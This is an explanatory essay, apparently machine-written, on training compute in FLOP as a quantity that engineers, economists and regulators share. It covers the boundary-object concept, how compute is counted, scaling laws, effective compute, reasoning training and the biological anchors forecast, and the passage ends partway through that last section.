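# Training compute as a shared quantity among engineers, economists and regulators

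## What a boundary object is and what training compute is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train one AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a large AI model takes so many of these steps that people write the totals as powers of ten. One total that comes up often is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

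Four groups use figures like this one. Engineers use them to predict how well a model will perform before they pay to train it. Forecasters ask how far 10^25 FLOP is from the compute needed to train an AI with human-level abilities. Economists treat compute as an input to production that a firm buys, like labour or machinery. Legislators use the figure as a threshold. The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

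All four groups could read that figure off the same spreadsheet, but they may not mean the same thing by it, since one has prediction error in mind, another a date, another a cost and another a danger. Sociologists of science call something a boundary object when several groups use it together but each gives it its own meaning. The term comes from a study of a zoology museum. Applied to compute, it raises the question of whether the shared number helps these groups reason together or keeps them from noticing that they mean different things.

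### The number and its units

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training sets their values. To train a language model, developers feed it text split into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This happens over trillions of tokens. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so engineers can estimate the total from those two figures.

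Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In shorter later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions or to work through problems step by step. Training compute covers all of these stages but not inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Inference compute accumulates for as long as people use the model, and a model that took little compute to train can take a lot to run.

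FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres, and FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour. Chip makers advertise speeds, while engineers and regulators who discuss the size of a training run need the amount. "Compute" is also ambiguous, because people use it for the chips themselves too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it chose the phrase "FLOP thresholds" for the agreement's legal limits to avoid that confusion.

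To give a sense of scale, the table shows how long these totals would take one chip, 10,000 chips, and the world's eight billion people if each person did one sum per second. The chip times are based on each chip running constantly at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a data-centre AI chip from the early 2020s.

| Total | One chip | 10,000 chips | Everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
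| 10^23 FLOP | 3 years | 3 hours | 400,000 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 years | 12 days | 40 million years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,170 years | 116 days | 400 million years |

Real chips do stand idle, waiting for data or for each other, so actual training runs take longer than this.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much arithmetic as one of 10^25, although the notation makes the two look close. Policy thresholds differ widely on this scale. MIRI's example agreement would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure. The AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 US export-control rule, used 10^26, ten times the EU figure, to identify what it called "controlled models". The thresholds also stay fixed while the industry trains larger models. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

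### The museum in Berkeley

Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher, developed the idea of a boundary object from the early records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) found that the museum's work went ahead without consensus. They concluded that people do not need consensus to cooperate, contrary to the common view that scientists cooperate because nature has forced them to agree.

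The museum relied on people who wanted different things from it. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded it in 1908, paid for the building and the salaries, and approved its spending in minute detail. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it. Joseph Grinnell, the director she chose, wanted to develop a theory of how changes in the environment cause species to change. Darwin had said little about the environmental forces that drive natural selection, and Grinnell hoped to explain them. To do that, he needed to know which animals lived together, where and in what season, over many decades.

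Amateur collectors liked camping and trying to outwit the animals, and they hoped science would add credibility to their conservation work. University administrators judged the museum by the money and prestige it brought them. Trappers wanted cash. Alexander complained in 1911 that it seemed almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without whacking it on the head, which broke the skull.

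Grinnell gave these people instructions rather than trying to win them over to his theory. A collector had to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a standard format, and preserve the animal in a standard way. The records mattered as much as the animal. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label, "a specimen is just dead meat". Amateurs could learn the rules without any training in biology, and biologists could use the results long afterwards. Star and Griesemer credit these methods with much of the museum's success, because rules about how to collect let people put aside their differences about why they were collecting.

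Besides shared methods, the groups needed things that all of them could use, called boundary objects. A boundary object has to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". It is loosely structured when the groups use it together and tightly structured when a single group uses it for its own work. A trapper could sell a bobcat skin, Alexander could see it as a preserved piece of vanishing California, and Grinnell could treat it as evidence of where a subspecies lived, but it was the same skin from the same place for all three.

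Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object, and they add that the list is far from complete.

- A repository is an orderly, indexed pile of things, such as a library or the museum itself. Each group takes what it needs from the pile and does not have to negotiate over purposes.
- An ideal type is a description vague enough to serve many cases, though it fits none of them exactly. Their example is the species, a concept that describes no actual specimen.
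- Coincident boundaries are a shared outline with different contents. Collectors and biologists both drew maps of California with the same state borders. The collectors marked campsites and trails, while the biologists shaded in "life zones", an ecological unit.
- A standardised form is a set of blanks that people in scattered places fill in the same way, so that information can travel a long distance unchanged.

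Training compute partly resembles the last two. The count is like an entry on a form, because a developer writes down one number in one unit and a reader in another profession can use it without knowing how the model works. A compute threshold is more like the border of California, because everyone can agree that a model is above 10^25 FLOP and still have their own view of what that means.

No published study appears to have applied Star and Griesemer's term to training compute, so the comparison is an interpretation, and it is strained in places. The museum's director had a budget and could insist on properly labelled skins. Nobody has similar authority over engineers, economists and legislators, and some of them may never need anything from the others.

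### What does not count as a boundary object

Star discussed the limits of the concept in a 2010 essay, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*. By then she had given dozens of talks on boundary objects, and audiences kept asking her whether everything was one. The essay also came out in English as "This Is Not a Boundary Object" and later in a German collection of her work, *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017).

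Star replied that most authors had taken up only one of the concept's three parts, interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups read the same thing differently. That is true of practically any object. They had neglected the other two parts. One is that a boundary object takes its shape from what groups need to know and do when they work together. The other is that people go back and forth between the vague version they share and the precise version they have tailored to their own use, which Star compared to a boat tacking.

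She found the concept most useful at the scale of organisations. She thought an analyst would learn more from studying the people who make, advertise and distribute American flags, and the arrangements among them, than from observing that many people interpret the flag in different ways. She considered a single word usually too small to be a boundary object, although she allowed that a word on the Rosetta Stone might have been one while archaeologists and classicists were deciphering it together. *Revisiting the notion of Boundary Object*, Trompette and Vinck's introduction to a special journal issue, similarly complains that the concept's link with infrastructure, meaning the standards and routines behind the object, weakened as the term was applied to ever more kinds of object. Trompette and Vinck wanted to restore that link.

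By this standard, training compute is a boundary object only if an economist and a lawyer understand "10^25 FLOP" differently and each use the figure in a way that depends on the other's work.

One of Star's cases shows why such sharing can be both useful and risky. In the nineteenth century the physiologist David Ferrier mapped the functions of the monkey brain by applying electric current to its surface. He had no human subjects, so he copied the areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star likens this to laying a plan of the Paris metro over Cleveland to explain Cleveland's traffic. The drawing was wrong about human anatomy, but the paper was an enormous success. Star's explanation is that doctors and laboratory researchers needed something to point at when they talked to each other, and each side could adapt the drawing when it needed a real map.

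Standard forms can also lose information. The same circle of researchers asked the families of epileptic patients to record seizures on printed sheets. In the margins, the families added details that the sheets had no space for, such as too much hot soup the day before, exposure to the night air, or a carriage ride alone. The doctors treated these notes as unimportant, and the notes were lost in the files. Star saw this as an example of a general pattern. Over time, administrators and regulators try to make the shared version of an object equivalent to its local versions, but every system they standardise leaves some things that fit no category. People who fall outside the categories may then start building boundary objects of their own.

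In the 1990s the historian of physics Peter Galison described a related arrangement, which he called a trading zone. He drew on anthropologists' studies of peoples who exchange goods without sharing a language or a culture. Two groups can agree on the rules of a trade even if they attach different significance to the goods or disagree about what the trade means. Galison used this to explain how physicists and engineers built radar and particle detectors together. They worked out a simplified common language, like the pidgins that grow up in ports, and some such languages become rich enough to count as full ones. The builders of radar shared the term "equivalent circuits", for example, which the physicists tied to field theory and the engineers to their radio equipment. Galison looks mainly at language, whereas Star looks at the object, so his idea draws attention to the vocabulary that has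 grown up around the compute count, such as "scaling law" and "compute threshold". Later writers on trading zones add a warning from the development of MRI scanners. Surgeons saw a lesion in a scan where an engineer would have recognised a flaw caused by how the operators were using the machine, and it took someone who knew both physics and surgery to find the mistake.

### Three tests

Different readings of a number are easy to find and prove little, so the uses of compute need a stricter test. The museum and Star's later essay suggest three questions to ask about each use.

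The test is whether a finding in one field changed an estimate or a rule in another. At Berkeley, Grinnell built his ecological theories partly on skins and notebooks that amateurs had brought in. The equivalent for compute would be an economist who changes a growth forecast after engineers revise a formula, or a regulator who moves a threshold after researchers measure what models near it can do. Some exchange between the fields plainly exists. Kumar and Manning apply a forecast of training runs to the thresholds that governments have set. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* as an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, which wanted evidence for policymaking under the AI Act. But a commissioned study or a citation shows only that someone offered the knowledge, not that it changed an estimate or a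 rule.

Did the users state how compute translates into what they cared about? Hardly anyone cares about arithmetic operations for their own sake. Compute is a proxy, used in place of something harder to measure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explicitly presents training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and a threshold as a "regulatory trigger" that identifies a subset of models for attention. The argument has two links, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, and either could fail separately. A good statement of the translation would give the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds and how sure anyone can be of that, rather than only that bigger models are more dangerous. If a field leaves the link unstated, people in other fields can't check it, and an engineer who knows that the link is weak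 may never learn that a law or a forecast depends on it.

Training compute has already failed at least once to track the capability it stood for. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, substantially outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions after a small amount of reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the same compute would have brought negligible gains if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining. An operation in reasoning training therefore improved performance far more than an extra one in pretraining would have, but a single total counts them equally. Like the seizure sheets, the total leaves out a detail that turned out to matter, in this case the stage of training in which the compute was used.

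Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noticed the problem, but agreeing on a revision is harder. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements and invited comments from the public. Participants generally favoured using several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

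A use of compute can pass one of these tests and fail another. An economist might specify exactly what compute does in a model but never change a figure in response to engineers' findings. A legislator might adopt a figure from engineers without the assumptions that made it informative. The second case is more worrying because two groups that agree on a number can easily believe they agree about what it measures.

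## How engineers count training compute and what they predict from it

The count itself rests on assumptions, because no meter in a data centre adds up floating-point operations. Engineers calculate the total either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. If a developer has published enough detail, anyone can do both calculations and compare the results, which gives some idea of how far to trust a figure like 10^25 FLOP.

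### Counting from the model

The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the reasoning behind the 6. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and engineers call this step the forward pass. The software then works back through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six.

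Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published both N and D. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, because that computation depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. Putting Llama's dimensions into the fuller formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give adds about 2 per cent for passages of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used in the main stage of pretraining. The chip maker NVIDIA gives a higher count in its benchmarking guide for the same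 model, 2.17 × 10^16 operations per passage, which would come to about 4.1 × 10^25 over the whole run, 9 per cent above 6ND. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, reports a detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, where 6ND gives 6.3 × 10^24.

### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

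Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, is always well below 100 per cent. Meta trained Llama on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format Meta used. With 16,384 chips running together, Meta got about 400 trillion operations per second from each, or roughly 40 per cent of the peak.

Meta also disclosed that training the model took 30.84 million chip-hours, a figure that Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces from Meta's documentation. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second, the total would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 per cent more than 6ND gives.

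Idle time is the most likely explanation. Meta's log lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory, and chips waiting for a restart add to the hours without doing any arithmetic. The hours may also cover some later stages of training. If the true total is 3.8 × 10^25, the chips averaged about 35 per cent of their peak speed over all the hours Meta counted. The Apertus developers had the same problem. Their main run used about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They estimate that a realistic repeat would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours.

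An error of 17 per cent is small compared with the tenfold gaps between legal thresholds, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose model comes out at 9 × 10^24. Outsiders often face more uncertainty, because many leading developers publish neither N nor D for their newest models. Even Anthropic's 2026 disclosure gave only an upper limit for most of its models.

### Choices that change the count

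Disagreements about what to include can be much larger than errors of measurement.

Hardware-based estimates of training compute also depend on number format. Chips can work faster if they store each number less precisely. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Meta had used 8-bit numbers, at the same 40 per cent utilisation, would estimate almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama. The 6ND method avoids this mistake because it ignores the hardware, but it also counts 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications equally, although an 8-bit one takes about half as long.

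A "mixture-of-experts" model contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. The largest Qwen3 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for any one token, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N when it calculates compute for such models, which is correct because idle sub-networks do no arithmetic. This method puts the Qwen3 model at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold. Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold.

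A harder question is whether to include compute that went into other models. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives three totals for Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller open models: 1.34 × 10^24, 2.46 × 10^24 and 5.80 × 10^24 FLOP. The lowest covers only the student's own training. The middle one apparently adds the compute the teacher used to process the same text. The highest also adds the compute used to train the teacher, which the calculation takes to be the larger Gemma 3 27B.

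The EU's rules for measuring training compute include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. Epoch AI leaves it out of its own estimates. Epoch estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and calls this an extreme case.

Reinforcement learning does not fit the 6ND formula well. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, and the software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, and developers may train the model on only some of the attempts. The total compute therefore can't be calculated from the number of tokens in the training set alone. At first, leaving reinforcement learning out of the count made little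 difference. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement-learning stage of Llama-Nemotron, a model that NVIDIA built on Llama 3. That is less than half a per cent of the compute Meta used to train the original.

Developing a model also takes training runs that are never released. *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family of small models for scientific study, reports that training one model of each size took 136,070 chip-hours. The project used 544,280 in total, because the team trained two versions of each model and then had to train both sets again. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, says that theory gives little guidance on reinforcement learning, so the team had to run many experiments to find good settings, and that a figure for pretraining hours alone leaves out these experiments. The count for the finished model is the right input to a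 formula that predicts how good that model will be, but the total compute needed to develop it is larger.

### From compute to loss

Engineers count training compute because it lets them forecast a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text, before they pay for the training run. Perplexity expresses the same error on another scale, and some recent proposals would use perplexity to limit AI development.

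In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law of model size, dataset size and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by about the same percentage. They also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger.

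Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on about four times as much text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for both models and for OpenAI's GPT-3.

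| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with almost the same compute, yet Chinchilla was the better model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, Chinchilla scores 111 and Gopher 104, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

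*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the errors that later researchers found in the 2020 study by Kaplan's team. The team had studied models that were too small, left out the parameters that convert tokens into the network's inputs, and used the same warm-up period, in which training updates gradually get larger, for every size of model.

Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula:

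L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, which shrinks as N grows. The third is the error from having a finite amount of text, which shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

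Those constants did not fit the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues refitted the formula to data points read off a chart in Hoffmann's paper and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also showed that the original margins of error were far too narrow for the number of models involved.

Suppose a developer has 10^25 FLOP for training a model. A popular rule of thumb from Hoffmann's work is to use 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of 10^25/120, or about 290 billion parameters, and D is about 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's printed constants should give roughly the same split, but the loss they predict is lowest at about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, or more than 120 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, the best split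 is about 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter, which is close to the rule and to Chinchilla itself.

Even a correct fit holds only for one recipe and one kind of data. Meta fitted its own scaling law for Llama 3 by training models at several compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each budget it tried a range of model sizes, plotted the losses and took the lowest point of the curve as the best size. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, twice the rule of thumb. Meta also found that the curves became flatter at larger budgets, so a small error in the split between parameters and tokens has almost no effect on the loss.

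Developers sometimes deliberately depart far from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The same 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters at the 20-to-1 ratio, with a lower loss. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, which may matter more to a company that expects many users.

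### What loss leaves out

With Besiroglu's constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that increasing compute tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, lowers the loss from 1.96 to 1.91. The avoidable part of the loss, above the floor of 1.82, falls by about a third. Engineers can check this precise forecast once the run ends, but they can't tell from it whether the model will be able to write a working program or pass a chemistry exam.

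Meta forecast benchmark scores from training compute in two steps. It first used its small models to relate training compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers on a benchmark. It then related that probability to the share of questions a model gets right, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models and the older Llama 2 family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the 405B model's actual score, although training that model took 3,800 times as much compute as training the largest of the small ones.

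That success covers one benchmark, one developer and a training method that stayed the same. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues survey cases that went differently. On some tasks accuracy stays flat while the loss keeps falling, and on a few benchmarks bigger models do worse than smaller ones. Accuracy can also jump suddenly at a certain model size.

Engineers treat training compute as a budget for reducing loss. Under stated conditions, they can predict roughly how much a given amount of compute will reduce loss, and they can publish a correction when the numbers turn out wrong. This is about as clear as any account of what compute stands for. But the prediction only covers loss. An economist interested in useful work or a regulator interested in danger must also establish how loss relates to those outcomes, and the scaling law provides no evidence for that.

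### Effective compute

A scaling law also holds only while methods stay the same. Researchers find better network designs and cleaner data, and these improvements, called algorithmic progress, reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. To compare models from different years, engineers and forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since a base year and call the result effective compute. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that base-year methods needed, a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

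The first number is a count of the operations performed. The second is an estimate of how many operations the same result would have taken with older methods. This estimate depends on how one measures algorithmic progress, and the estimates vary widely.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) started from Hoffmann's formula. They replaced the parameter count N and the amount of data D with "effective" versions that grow by a constant percentage each year, so that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it does. They fitted this formula to the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and newspapers. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That would multiply efficiency by 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.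 The compute actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion.

Ho's team warned against taking the 22,000 literally, because no pair of models in their data showed a gain close to that large. It is also hard to separate statistically the effects of new methods and bigger budgets on the models, because developers tended to adopt both at the same time.

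A second study, from a partly overlapping team, used benchmarks instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score per model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the team compared models within Llama families, which Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only compute could explain the differences in score within a family, so the team could work out how much a given increase in compute raises capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods, and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

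The sixfold figure is about twice the 2024 rate. One plausible reason is that benchmark scores also reflect improvements in the later stages of training, which the 2024 study excluded. But the new estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold gains per year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, and the authors could not explain the difference.

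Both studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent inventions from a small modern language model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other papers' estimates for inventions they had not tested still gave a total factor of less than 100, far below 22,000.

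They then compared whole designs at a range of sizes. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that the LSTM did. To reach a better level it needed a twenty-ninth, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350, and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's by a further factor of 3.7. Including all other changes, they estimated a total reduction by a factor of 3,360, of which these two switches accounted for 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

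This complicates the use of effective compute, because a gain in efficiency now depends on both the size of the training run and the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The developer's efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the advantage stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who applies "sixfold a year" to a small laboratory, or to a world in which compute has stopped growing, could be badly wrong.

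The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The factor of 350 comes from extending a line across that distance, so a slightly different slope would change it a lot. Scale may also inflate estimates of progress less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods rather than with an LSTM. In his made-up example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that would have needed 10^26 with its 2025 methods, a gain of about three. If the company had held its compute at the 2025 level of 10^25, the gain would have been 2.5, so scale inflates the one-year figure only slightly. Davidson calls on companies to publish the measurements that would settle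 the question.

### Reasoning training and inference

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer and have let them use much more compute while answering. Both changes have further weakened the link between training FLOP and capability.

The o1 model already mentioned is the clearest case. Epoch AI compares o1-high, the model's strongest setting, with GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high 77 per cent. On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. Epoch estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4o. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scores 142 and the various versions of GPT-4o score between 128 and 130. The first GPT-4o, released 14 months after the original GPT-4, scored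 less than three points higher than it.

OpenAI never said that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and Epoch describes both this and its figure for the extra compute as a best guess. o1-high also writes out far more reasoning for each question, so the gap in scores reflects inference compute as well as training. The starting point is known with more certainty for R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. R1-Zero solved 10 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of this training and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Epoch estimates that this took about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

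Epoch says pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so it mattered less then that an operation in reasoning training differs in value from one in pretraining. But Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training could soon make up most of the total, and nobody has a scaling law for the mixture that is as well tested as Hoffmann's is for pretraining.

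The training count excludes inference compute, which is easy to estimate. Answering a question requires only forward passes, which take about 2N operations per token. A 500-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much inference compute, while the training compute stays the same. A system can also generate many separate answers and pick the best or the most common one. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, accuracy with such methods often rises by about the same amount each time inference compute doubles, at least for a while.

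Training takes 6N FLOP per token and use takes 2N, so the total compute for use equals that for training once people have run three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A company with a popular reasoning model may therefore prefer to train a smaller one and use the saved compute for longer answers, which would lower its training compute without making the product less capable.

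Tools have a similar effect. Epoch points out that OpenAI's o3 model does significantly better on tests when it can use tools such as web search, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to other software. Neither change requires further training.

Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to come from the developers that use the most compute, so a high compute count remains a reasonable sign that a new model deserves attention. Compute is less useful for comparing models from different years. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the change came at roughly the same time as the arrival of reasoning models. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it ranked second among the 67 models Epoch was tracking. Epoch's *Llama 3.1-405B* page now lists it as 169th out of 248, and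 many of the models above it took less compute to train.

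## The biological anchors report: forecasting AI from the compute of the brain

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, but not the loss at which a model could do a scientist's job. Anyone using compute to forecast when AI will reach that level needs an estimate of this threshold. Ajeya Cotra looked to biology for one in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, here means AI powerful enough to speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 per cent a year to 30. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk since renamed Coefficient Giving.

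She estimated how much compute a developer would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it. She based the first estimate on six anchors, biological quantities that suggest how much compute human-level AI might take. Most of them depend on the speed of the human brain.

### How fast a brain computes

Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that speed for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

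One method counts the brain's signals. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales the compute up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. His remaining method is based on how fast parts of the brain exchange information.

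He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be necessary. The estimate is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten even before it is used in a forecast. It is also a speed, which has to be multiplied by a length of time to get total compute, and much of the difference between the anchors comes from which length of time they use.

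### One lifetime or the whole of evolution

The simplest choice is the time a person takes to grow up and learn. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This lifetime anchor is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Meta used 38 times the anchor's compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the model did not transform the economy.

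Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough, so she put the median requirement a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that some AI systems had needed far more training data or practice than people do. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 years of game time, while human professionals practise for a few years. Babies may also inherit a head start, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move.

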